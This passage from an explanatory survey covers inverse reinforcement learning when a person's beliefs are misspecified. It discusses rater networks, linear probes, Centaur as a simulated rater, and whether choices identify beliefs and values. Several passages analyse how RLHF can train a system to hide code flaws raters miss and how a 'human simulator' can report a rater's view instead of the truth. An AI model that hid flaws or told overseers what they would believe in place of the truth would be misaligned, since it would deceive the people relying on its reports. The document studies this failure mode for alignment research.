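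The smoothness condition also fails in some ordinary situations. It requires, roughly, that if raising the value of chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes them more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, although it seems plausible for ice cream.

They also work out what the bound implies for false beliefs about how the world responds to actions. Let Δ_P be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the outcome probabilities that the person believes in and the ones the learner assumes they believe in (adding up the differences for all outcomes). Then

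$$D \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward and γ the discount factor. So D must go to zero as the learner's picture of the person's beliefs becomes accurate. But with five actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the factor in front of Δ_P is 1,000, and with γ = 0.99 it is 100,000. A person who plans far ahead can turn a small misconception about each step into a large change of behaviour.

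### Experiments with false beliefs

These formulas give the worst case under the stated conditions, so Hong and colleagues also measured the errors that occurred in tests. In the first set, a simulated person moved around a grid towards a goal whose value the learner had to infer, past lava and a nearer stopping point worth 1. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The person thought this happened less often, and so headed for the distant goal when stopping early would have been safer. The learner assumed the person knew the true odds. In three grids, its error about the goal's value rose gradually as the person's choice probabilities moved further from those the learner's model predicted. The results were similar when the simulated person had correct beliefs but cared too little about the future.

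The researchers then turned to Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues had used, and made the position of the landing pad the unknown value. Simulated players who misjudged the engine's power again produced errors that grew gradually, as did players still learning the game.

For a test with real behaviour, the researchers had ten people play the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity, so they often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner's model of the player started as a nearly perfect pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation. The more they mixed in, the more accurately the learner estimated where the players wanted to land.

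This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, and a person's values would require many. The mixing procedure also improves every part of the model at once, whereas a real developer usually corrects one mistake and leaves others in place.

Correcting one mistake in the model can make the inferred value less accurate. Suppose the observer thinks the man with the ticket puts his chance of winning at 4%, when he puts it at 2%, and that the sure gain is worth 2 to him, when it is worth 1. She infers that the prize is worth 2 / 0.04 = 50, which is right because her two mistakes cancel. If she then corrects only the probability, she infers 2 / 0.02 = 100. Under Hong and colleagues' theorem, the limit on the error falls as the overall model improves, but the error itself can rise along the way.

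Ignoring a person's limitations altogether is usually a bad choice. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that knew the type of bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the biases themselves. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. As in the café example, the learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality mistakes the person's ignorance of the better reward for a lack of interest in it, and infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

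### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) look for the exact set of harmless errors. The learner assumes that a rule f turns the person's reward function R into behaviour, but the person's real rule is g. The learner sees the behaviour g(R) and finds a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The error is harmless if R′ is always equivalent to R, for instance because both rank all policies in the same order.

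They prove that, provided f is good enough to give an equivalent reward function when it is correct, the harmless errors are precisely those where

$$g(R) = f(t(R))$$

for some transformation t that turns every reward function into an equivalent one. In other words, the person must behave just as the assumed person would behave with equivalent values. Being wrong about β is an example. Someone with β = 2 acts exactly like someone with β = 1 whose rewards are all twice as large, and doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

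False beliefs about what actions do are different. Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order only if we can get from one to the other by three kinds of change:

- multiplying all rewards by a positive number;
- adding bonuses to states in a way that cancels out over a whole trajectory, apart from a term that depends on where it starts (*potential shaping*);
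- changing the rewards for different outcomes of an action in a way that leaves their average the same (*redistribution*).

Redistribution depends on the probability of each outcome, so it is harmless only for someone who has those probabilities right. Suppose we no longer know that losing is worth 0 for the ticket with an even chance of winning. Winning could be worth 2 and losing 0, or winning could be worth 102 and losing −100. Both pairs average 1, so someone who thinks the chance is even behaves the same way with either. If the real chance of winning is 52%, the ticket is worth 0.52 × 2 = 1.04 with the first pair, but 0.52 × 102 − 0.48 × 100 = 5.04 with the second.

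We could make the gap as large as we like by choosing more extreme values, even if the real chance were 50.1%. So if a learner is allowed to score every outcome of every action separately, any error about the probabilities, however small, is unsafe. Knowing the man's beliefs perfectly doesn't solve this, because his choices reveal only the average score weighted by the probabilities he believes in, and a system acting for him needs the average weighted by the real ones.

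The observer in the opening example avoided this problem by assuming that a losing ticket was worth nothing. She could instead have learned this from a second ticket. If the man thinks the second ticket has a 90% chance of winning the same prize, and values it at 1.8, then winning must be worth 2 and losing 0. Skalse and Abate, in their longer 2024 study, cite work showing that observing behaviour in several environments can reduce the ambiguity in this way. They also cite research on a related mistake, which is being wrong about the options the person was choosing between, and report that it can be catastrophic. For example, if the man at lunch has never heard of café C, his walk to B is no evidence of how he would rate C.

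Sorting errors only into harmless and harmful puts a learner that misranks two almost equally good policies in the same category as one that prefers a disastrous policy. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) therefore measures the distance between the true and inferred reward functions.

### Why good predictions are not enough

A developer can catch some mistakes in a belief model by testing how well it predicts what people do, but a model can predict behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong values.

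Suppose the man thinks that each ticket in a lottery has a 2% chance of winning, but the observer thinks he believes it is 4%. She infers that the prize is worth 25 to him, when it is actually worth 50. She still values a ticket to him correctly, at 1, because 0.04 × 25 and 0.02 × 50 are equal. She therefore correctly predicts every choice he makes between a ticket and a sure gain, and testing her model on more of these choices would not reveal her error. But if he had to choose between the prize itself and a sure gain worth 30, he would take the prize, and she would predict that he would take the sure gain.

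Her model works on the tickets because her two mistakes cancel out, but it fails when she uses only one of the mistaken estimates. This matters because developers infer values to use them in new situations, often with better information than the person had. If an AI system has information about whether a ticket will win, the probability the man assigned is irrelevant. The system must instead rely on the value he places on the prize, which the observer got wrong.

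So the developer has to choose test situations where the person's beliefs are different, or where the developer has good reason to know them. For example, the observer could show the man a bag with one winning ball and nine losing ones, so that they both know his chance of winning is 10%. A draw is worth 5 to him, but she predicts 2.5, so she would be surprised to see him turn down a sure gain worth 4. No such test exists in some other cases, such as the CUDA task, where the wrong returns that Lang and colleagues found predict every possible comparison correctly.

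Developers can also test the method on people whose values they already know. Hong and colleagues could tell that their estimates were improving because they knew where the landing pad was. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work elsewhere, but one that passes may still fail when people pursue their own goals, which may involve beliefs that the test tasks didn't.

The developer can also ask people what they believe, as Manski recommended, and repeat the inference with every belief model that is consistent with their answers. If the man says that his chance of winning is "a few per cent", the observer might try probabilities from 2% to 4%, which puts the value of the prize between 25 and 50. That range is accurate enough for her to decide whether to buy him the prize at a cost worth 10 to him. If the cost is worth 30, she has to find out more about his beliefs first.

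## Could a language model stand in for the person's beliefs?

Nobody can list everything a rater might notice or overlook. Lang and Forré therefore suggest that a developer take the belief model from a large AI network, such as a language model, instead of writing it by hand. The developer would need two versions of the network: a *world network*, which takes a whole trajectory as input and represents what happened, and a *rater network*, which takes only what the rater saw and represents what the rater believes happened.

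She ignores the networks' outputs and uses their *activations*, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. Each activation plays the part of a feature. The procedure has three steps:

1. Feed the rater network everything the rater has scored, and record its activations.
2. Find one weight for each activation, so that the weighted sums match the rater's scores. This set of weights is a *linear reward probe*.
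3. Apply the same weights to the world network's activations for any trajectory. The weighted sum is the trajectory's estimated return.

If w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, step 2 solves the equation on the left and step 3 uses the one on the right:

$$\sum_i \hat\varepsilon_i(o)\,w_i = G_O(o) \qquad\qquad G(\tau) = \sum_i \hat\lambda_i(\tau)\,w_i$$

For the rater who values valid code at 3 and a vulnerability at −10, suppose each network has only two activations. One is the strength of validity plus the strength of the vulnerability, and the other is the first strength minus the second.

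| Code | Rater's score | Rater network | World network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, no flaw | 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Valid, obvious flaw | −7 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Valid, subtle flaw that the rater misses | 3 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

The scores give w₁ + w₂ = 3 and 2w₁ = −7, so the weights are −3.5 and 6.5. The developer can apply them to the world network without finding out what either activation means. They give the code with the subtle flaw a value of 2 × (−3.5) = −7, although the rater gave it 3.

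The example works because the rater network makes exactly the same mistake as the rater. If its activations had also reflected the subtle flaw, they would have been (2, 0) for both a block scored −7 and a block scored 3. The best fit would then assign both blocks a value of −2, as ordinary RLHF would. If the activations had reflected neither flaw, all three blocks would have had the same activations, and no weights could have explained the −7.

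The world network also has to be accurate. Lang and Forré give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Only a network far more capable than any human mathematician could represent whether the hypothesis is true. They assume such capability because their proposal is meant for very powerful AI systems. The developer therefore has to trust the network on the questions where she is least able to check it.

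### Three ways to build the rater network

The simplest option is to use the same network twice. When the developer fits the probe, the network reads only what the rater saw. Lang and Forré suggest this for research on tasks where information is absent from the observation, so greater intelligence wouldn't help anyone recover it. The procedure is then ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model reads the log while it learns from the rater's scores and reads the whole trajectory only afterwards.

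However, two readers who are missing the same information may still guess differently. In the NumPy task, one rater was 90% sure that a silent log meant NumPy was installed, and another was 10% sure. A network that reads the silent log produces one set of activations, which can match at most one of these raters. The option also wouldn't suit the robot hand example if a network could tell from the shadows that the hand wasn't touching the object.

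The second option is to prompt the network. Lang and Forré suggest the prompt "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", or further training to the same end. They worry that this may change the network's outputs without changing its activations. They cite studies in which researchers could sometimes tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was false. Similarly, a prompted network might output the rater's score of 3 while its activations still encoded the subtle flaw. The prompt would not help in that case, because the probe reads the activations.

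The third option is an earlier *checkpoint*, a copy of the network that developers saved partway through training. It would be less capable, so it might have the same blind spots as the rater, but it might equally have different ones. A half-trained network could miss an error that any programmer would see, yet detect an obscure one that few programmers know about. What an activation represents may also change as training continues, in which case weights fitted to the checkpoint would give meaningless results when applied to the finished network.

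Lang and Forré call the rater network the most speculative part of their proposal. No published study appears to have built both networks and tested the whole procedure. Lang and Forré suggest starting with simulated raters with known beliefs, as in the earlier CUDA and NumPy experiments, so that researchers can work out in advance which values the feedback would leave undetermined.

### Are the rater's concepts in the network?

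Even a perfect imitation of the rater's mistakes would help only if a linear map could turn the model's activations into the features the rater cares about, which is one of the conditions in the covering theorem. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks encode concepts linearly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) traces it to early language models, in which the difference between the representations of "man" and "woman" was roughly the same as that between "king" and "queen". In the modern version, each concept has its own direction in activation space, and a text's activations are a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present.

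Lang and Forré cite many studies that support the hypothesis, but *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) still describes it as a conjecture. Even if it is true, a linear probe may not be able to recover every concept. A network may represent more concepts than it has activations, so their directions overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. Suppose two activations encode three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A linear probe for the third concept would have to give 0 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both of its weights would therefore be 0, so it would also give 0 for (1, 1) and miss the third concept. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) makes the general point that a network can encode a concept linearly even when no linear calculation can recover it.

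One way to try to separate overlapping concepts is to assume that only a few are present at a time, which makes (1, 1) more likely to be the third concept alone than the first two together. A *sparse autoencoder* applies this assumption with a small network, which researchers train to rebuild a larger network's activations from a long list of candidate features, using only a few for each input. Lang and Forré give sparse autoencoders as examples of the translation they need. But in the usual design, only the step from features back to activations is linear. The proposal needs the opposite step, which is nonlinear because it sets weak signals to zero.

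An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well without finding the right concepts. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), very different lists of features can rebuild the same activations when concepts are correlated or when some are special cases of others. Researchers can check a list against the true features only in artificial settings, where they chose those features themselves. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that simple autoencoder designs have trouble with concepts whose directions are similar. Some concepts may not have a single direction, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers concepts that lie along curves or surfaces.

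None of this refutes the proposal, which requires only that a translation exist for the features that affect the rater's values. But the theorem requires an exact translation, and overlapping directions would make it approximate. The developer also fits the probe to what raters saw, but then applies it to whole trajectories and trains a policy that produces new kinds of trajectory. Sparse autoencoders have failed when their inputs changed in such ways. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* attributes these failures to the autoencoders' fixed method of reading features rather than to superposition itself, so better methods may exist.

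### Centaur

Centaur is the most ambitious model to learn from for a developer who wants to train a network to make human mistakes. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe building it from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained the model to predict each choice. The experiments covered gambling, memory, learning and other subjects.

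The researchers then tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not trained on. It gave a person's actual choice a typical probability of 64% (converted from the reported log-likelihoods), compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for specialised psychological models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well when the experiments were changed. For example, one game in the training data was about spaceships, and Centaur kept its advantage in a version about magic carpets (60%, against 54% for a specialised model).

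One result about activations is directly relevant to the rater network. Binz and colleagues used brain scans of 94 people playing the game and found that Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's did. So training a network on people's choices can make its activations more like brain activity. But a correlation with average activity in a brain region does not show that the activations contain a particular rater's false belief about a block of code.

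Predicting the next choice is also easier than it sounds. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap halfway through. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right about most of the person's choices. But if the program plays the game itself, it will never switch machines. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) let Centaur play this game by itself. Centaur had predicted a simulated player's choices better than Llama had, but in its own play it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all.

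They also tested Centaur on a gambling game in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Centaur did not show this effect when it played. Binz and colleagues, however, had reported human-like scores and exploration on the same game. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people do, either sticking to an old rule or failing to keep to the current one.

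Other critics examined why Centaur predicts well. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four experiments with an order to choose the letter J every time. Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models in all four. It did better with the real instructions, so they had some effect on its predictions. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu trace much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of a person's choices. When they removed the earlier choices, Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some tasks. This is a serious problem for a rater network, which has to infer what someone believes about a new piece of AI behaviour from the behaviour itself.

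*Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that the model lacks the most basic limits of human thought. Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. These limits matter here because they cause many of the mistakes a rater network has to copy. For example, someone who reads 400 lines of code may miss a flaw on the last line because they have forgotten the first.

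### Do simulated raters make human mistakes?

Some language models make mistakes in the same direction as people, but of a different size. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared how far models and people revise a forecast when it turns out to be wrong, on a scale from 0 (they leave it unchanged) to 1 (they move it all the way to the latest result).

| Forecaster | Stable conditions | Changing conditions |
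|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Llama 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 0.26 |

If the forecast was 100 and the result was 110, people in stable conditions would raise the next forecast by 5.9, though ideally they would not change it. GPT-4 would raise it by 1.6. In changing conditions, people would raise it by 8.9, close to the ideal 9.4, and GPT-4 would raise it by 3.3. So a developer who used GPT-4 to model how people revise their beliefs would correctly predict an increase in both conditions, but it would be less than half as large as the one people make.

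Newer models are not necessarily closer to people than these older ones. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested several families of models on an enlarged collection of experiments with about 208,000 participants. They compared *base models*, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that companies trained further as useful assistants. The assistants predicted people's choices less well than the base models in almost every comparison. The gap was small, but it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The gap was among the largest on reasoning problems, perhaps because companies train assistants to answer correctly and people often answer incorrectly.

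The same study bears on two of the proposed rater networks. Prompts that described a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference to how well a model predicted that person. Lang and Forré's prompt describes a typical rater, so this result doesn't rule it out, but it suggests that a prompt won't capture what a particular rater overlooks. Newer generations of base models were also better at predicting people. This counts somewhat against using earlier checkpoints, because we would expect the opposite if weaker models were more human-like. However, the study compared different generations of models, not checkpoints of a single model.

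Training looks more promising than prompting. Even on experiments outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than the model it was built from, by 0.28 standard deviations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that play the users of a chatbot and rate it. On 459 document tasks, a prompted model's ratings correlated only 0.07 with people's ratings. Training raised the correlation to 0.27, which is still weak. Human raters disagree with one another, so even a perfect simulation of one person would not reach a correlation of 1.

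A simulated rater can also make mistakes that people usually don't. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) cites a test in which adversarial attacks succeeded against GPT-4-Turbo 27% of the time and against humans 6% of the time. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that when researchers slightly reworded moral scenarios, the models' answers did not consistently match people's. Centaur and Llama did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, but they still had this problem.

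Even if training produced a network that gave every score a rater would give, the network might not share the rater's beliefs. It could give a 3 to the code with the subtle flaw by overlooking the flaw, as the rater did, or by detecting the flaw and giving it no weight. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues against Centaur that two systems can produce the same outputs while working quite differently inside. For a rater network, this difference determines whether the probe learns that vulnerabilities are bad.

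So the developer should train the rater network on what raters believe and not only on how they score. She could ask many raters whether a block of code contains a vulnerability, then check that the network's activations track their answers, including the wrong ones. Lang and Forré suggest a check of this kind in which researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the world network, apply it to the rater network, and see whether the readable features now match what people believe. The difficulties with autoencoders would make the result hard to interpret, but a clear failure would be informative.

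### Telling the rater instead

The developer could also correct the rater's mistakes before the rater gives a score. If an AI system points out the subtle flaw and the rater can confirm it, the rater will score the code at −7 and the developer won't need a rater network. Lang and Forré cite research in which a language model's critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries.

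This route requires trust in the source of the information. A rater can check a flaw that a critique points out, but may never learn of one that it omits. One response is to have a second AI system criticise the first, and so on, which leads to a debate in front of a human judge. In the studies that Lang and Forré cite, training debaters to be more persuasive helped judges find the truth. But debate works only if the judge can follow the arguments, and the two-network method is meant for cases where nobody can explain the problem to the rater.

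Informing the rater has an advantage when the developer and the rater disagree about values, as they did over the blunt criticism of a novel. The two-network method would lower the rater's score without the rater's input. If the developer instead tells the rater that the answer is harmful, the rater can object, and the developer learns that the rater hadn't overlooked anything.

The two approaches can also be combined. Some developers train a reward model only on easy cases, which raters judge correctly, and hope it will work on hard ones. Lang and Forré suggest fitting the probe to every case where the rater network represents the rater's beliefs correctly. Those cases would include both the easy ones and ones where the rater is wrong in a way the developer can predict.

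### The human simulator

A person could ask the AI system whether its code has a flaw, but they would need a truthful answer. Christiano and colleagues named the problem of getting one *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. The problem centres on a distinction, summarised in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), between a *direct translator*, which reports what the system itself represents as true, and a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence they have.

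Suppose the developer trains the system to answer questions about blocks of code that she has checked herself. Whenever she is right, a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answer, so both get full marks. When the code has a subtle flaw that she would miss, the direct translator reports the flaw, but the human simulator reports that the code is fine. If she has missed any flaws in the training blocks, the human simulator will score higher because it repeats her mistakes. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility proof shows that feedback on the system's behaviour alone can't guarantee that she gets the direct translator.

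There is some evidence that language models have the knowledge to be elicited. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites findings that they can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that some directions in their activations track truth. It proposes training a model on feedback from evaluators of varying quality, labelled by how good each evaluator is. Once the model is in use, the developer asks for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would approve. She has to trust that the model has learned what better evaluation means and will extend it correctly to an evaluator better than any in its training.

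Lang and Forré need a human simulator for the rater network, even though one would be a failure when the developer wants the truth. The danger is that the return function also relies on the simulator. A capable world network might have one activation for whether the code has a flaw and another for whether a typical rater would notice one. In the rater network, these two would nearly always match, because people who see a flaw usually assume that others would see it too. The scores would determine that the two weights add up to −10, but not the size of each.

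If the whole −10 is assigned to the flaw itself, the code with the subtle flaw is worth −7, which is correct. If it is all assigned to whether a rater would notice the flaw, the code is worth 3, and the system learns to hide its flaws, as it would under ordinary RLHF. In the terms of the earlier theory, the belief model is incomplete because the combination of a flaw and nobody noticing it never occurs in the rater network.

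The developer could supply the missing combination by showing the rater code with a subtle flaw. She includes a note that explains the flaw and adds that most reviewers missed it. The rater now believes that the code has a flaw and that a typical rater would not notice it. If the rater still scores the code at −7, the whole −10 must be due to the flaw. The developer needs trustworthy notes for only a few such cases, but the rater network must represent each note as the rater understands it.

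## Do a rational person's choices reveal beliefs and values separately?

A perfectly rational person's choices don't, on their own, reveal their beliefs and values separately. Even an observer who saw every choice the person would ever make, with no errors in the data, could work out both only by assuming something about the person's values that the choices can't confirm.

A rational person here means someone who always picks the option with the highest expected utility ("utility" is the usual word in decision theory for how much someone values an outcome). Let p(s) be the probability they give to state s, and u(x, s) the utility of receiving x in that state. A bet f that pays f(s) in state s is then worth

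$$EU(f) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(f(s),s)$$

The probability of a state and the utility of what happens in it only ever appear multiplied together. Suppose a woman is choosing between small bets on tomorrow's weather. Two different descriptions of her give the same products:

| | Probability of rain | Value of £1 if it rains | Product | Probability of dry weather | Value of £1 if it is dry | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
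| First description | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Second description | 0.2 | 25 | 5 | 0.8 | 6.25 | 5 |

A bet that pays £3 if it rains and £1 if it is dry is worth 3 × 5 + 1 × 5 = 20 on both descriptions. Every other bet also has the same value on both, so they rank all bets alike. We could write such a description for any probability of rain between 0 and 1 by setting the utility of each pound in a state to 5 divided by that state's probability.

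Watching her respond to evidence wouldn't distinguish the two descriptions either. If she hears a forecast that is four times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one, Bayes' rule raises her probability of rain from 50% to 80% on the first description and from 20% to 50% on the second. The products become 8 and 2 on the first, and 12.5 and 3.125 on the second. A pound paid in the rain is now worth four times as much to her as a pound paid in dry weather on both descriptions, so they still predict the same choices.

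### Savage's assumption

The second description may seem contrived, since few people care whether it is raining when they win a pound. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the classic account of how choices reveal probabilities, excludes it by assuming that an outcome's value does not depend on the state in which it occurs.

With that assumption, the observer can measure the woman's beliefs. If she is indifferent between £10 if it rains and £10 if it is dry, she thinks the two are equally likely. To measure other probabilities, the observer can offer her a choice between a bet on rain and a bet on a raffle whose 100 tickets she considers equally likely to win. If she is indifferent between winning £10 if it rains and winning £10 if one of 20 tickets comes up, her probability of rain is 20%. Once the observer knows her probabilities, her choices between gambles reveal her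 utilities, apart from the scale's zero and unit, which are arbitrary. Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them in this way.

Two of the axioms seem to guarantee that values don't depend on the state. Under the first, a person who prefers one outcome to another must prefer it in every state they consider possible. Under the second, the size of the prize must not affect which event they would rather bet on. Someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses on wet days and the reverse on dry days violates the first axiom, and the observer can see this from their choices.

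But the axioms concern only how a person ranks bets, and our two descriptions of the woman give the same ranking. Under the second description, she still prefers more money to less in any weather and is indifferent between betting on rain and on dry weather, whatever the prize. She therefore satisfies both axioms, even though a pound is worth four times as much to her in the rain. So the probabilities are unique only because Savage also assumes that a given prize has the same utility in every state.

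### Money in sickness and in health

This matters when the state changes how useful the prize is. Suppose the woman thinks she has a 20% chance of falling ill next year. If she were ill, a pound would be worth twice as much to her, because she would have to pay for care. A bet that pays £100 if she is ill is worth 0.2 × 2 × 100 = 40 to her. A bet that pays £50 if she is well is worth the same, since 0.8 × 1 × 50 = 40. An observer who follows Savage assumes that a pound is worth the same to her either way. The observer solves p × 100 = (1 − p) × 50 and concludes that the woman thinks she has a 33% chance of falling ill.

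Money might instead be worth half as much to her in illness, because she couldn't travel or eat out. She would then be indifferent between £100 if ill and £12.50 if well, and the observer would infer an 11% probability of illness. Her belief is 20% in both cases, but the observer would take her for a pessimist in the first and an optimist in the second.

Some evidence suggests that real people's utilities depend on their health in this way. In *What Good Is Wealth without Health?* (2013), Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo estimated that extra spending adds 10–25% less to older Americans' wellbeing when their number of chronic diseases rises by one standard deviation. They used people's reports of their own happiness, which are evidence from outside those people's choices.

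Savage's defenders can reply that "£100 while ill" and "£100 while well" are different outcomes, so each can have its own fixed utility. However, Savage's theory requires preferences over bets that pair any outcome with any state. The woman would have to rank a bet that pays "£100 while well" if she is ill, and it is hard to see what that would mean.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, add that even someone who accepts Savage's assumption has to decide which prizes have a constant value. In a simplified version of their two-currency example, a trader thinks that tomorrow a dollar is equally likely to be worth 100 yen (low) or 200 yen (high), and he cares only about how many yen he has. He is indifferent between 1,000 yen if the dollar is high and 1,000 yen if it is low, so an observer who offers bets in yen infers that he thinks the dollar is 50% likely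 to be high. But he is also indifferent between $1 if the dollar is high and $2 if it is low, since both are worth 200 yen. An observer who offers bets in dollars, and assumes that a dollar always has the same value to him, infers a probability of 67%. The trader satisfies Savage's axioms on both analyses, and each gives him a "unique" probability.

### Preferences about news

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which relies on a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, avoids the impossible bets. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, a person ranks propositions by how much they would welcome the news that each is true, so nobody has to imagine receiving an outcome in a state where it couldn't occur.

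The value of a piece of news is called its *desirability*. When there are several ways for the news to be true, its desirability is the average over those ways, weighted by their probabilities. If X and Y can't both be true, then

$$\text{des}(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{\text{prob}(X)\,\text{des}(X) + \text{prob}(Y)\,\text{des}(Y)}{\text{prob}(X) + \text{prob}(Y)}$$

The disadvantage is that even a complete ranking of all propositions doesn't determine the probabilities. If prob and des fit someone's ranking, so do

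$$\text{PROB}(X) = \text{prob}(X)\,\big(c\,\text{des}(X) + d\big) \qquad \text{DES}(X) = \frac{a\,\text{des}(X) + b}{c\,\text{des}(X) + d}$$

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the ranking in the same order;
- c des(X) + d > 0 for every X that the person considers possible, which keeps the probabilities positive;
- c des(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

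Suppose a student is waiting for an exam result. On one description, he thinks he has a 25% chance of a distinction, a 50% chance of a pass and a 25% chance of failing, with desirabilities of 1, 0 and −1. The desirability of T is then 0. Taking a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1 meets all three conditions and gives a second description:

| News | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
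|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 25% | 1 | 37.5% | 0.67 |
| Distinction or pass | 75% | 0.33 | 87.5% | 0.29 |
| Pass | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Distinction or fail | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Pass or fail | 75% | −0.33 | 62.5% | −0.40 |
| Fail | 25% | −1 | 12.5% | −2 |

The ranking is the same in both descriptions. In the first, the student thinks that failing is as likely as a distinction, and as bad as a distinction is good. In the second, he thinks failing is only a third as likely, but three times as bad as a distinction is good. Other values of c between −1 and 1 also work, so his probability of failing could be anything between 0 and 50%. (Bolker's theorem itself is about propositions that we can keep dividing into more specific ones, so three grades are only an illustration.)

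If there were no limit to how good or how bad news could be for the student, any value of c other than 0 would make some probability negative, so the probabilities would be unique. But an observer can't establish from a finite number of choices that someone's desirabilities have no limits.

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce proposed adding a ranking of propositions by how confident the person is in each. If the student is just as confident that he will fail as that he will get a distinction, the second description is wrong. This assumes that we can know how confident someone is independently of their preferences.

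### Choices over time

Most decisions that interest economists and AI developers are part of a sequence, so a person's beliefs include what they expect each action to lead to. Economists study such decisions with *dynamic discrete choice* models. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard version is mathematically the same as a common form of inverse reinforcement learning. Economists assume that passing moods the observer can't see affect each choice, while this form of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person values some randomness for its own sake. Both assumptions lead to the Boltzmann formula, so no amount of observed behaviour could show which one is right.

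*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and asks whether a policy determines the reward function, beliefs and discount factor behind it. It doesn't, partly because there are too many unknowns. With 10 states and three actions, the policy contains only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state add up to 1. The reward function alone contains 30, and the person's beliefs about which state follows each action contain 270.

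One reward function fits any policy in which every action has some chance, namely the logarithm of the policy itself. Suppose a student spends 80% of his evenings studying and 20% at the cinema. Give studying a reward of log 0.8 = −0.22 and the cinema a reward of log 0.2 = −1.61. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 then gives

$$P(\text{study}) = \frac{e^{\log 0.8}}{e^{\log 0.8}+e^{\log 0.2}} = \frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2} = 0.8$$

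In these models, the value of being in a state is the logarithm of the denominator, which is log 1 = 0. Every state therefore has the same value, so the student has no reason to plan ahead, and the formula reproduces his behaviour exactly.

In reality he prefers the cinema by 1 and studies because of the exam. He thinks an evening's study improves his future by about 2.4, so studying comes out ahead by 1.4. Rawat and Rust give the general relation between the two reward functions:

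$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - V(s)$$

Here π is the policy, r is the true reward function, γ is the discount factor, p contains the person's beliefs about what follows each action, and V is the value of being in a state. The logarithm of the policy mixes what he enjoys now with what he expects to gain later. If the university cancels the exam, he will study 1 / (1 + e), or about 27%, of the time. An observer who took the logarithm of his policy as his reward function would still predict that he studies 80% of the time.

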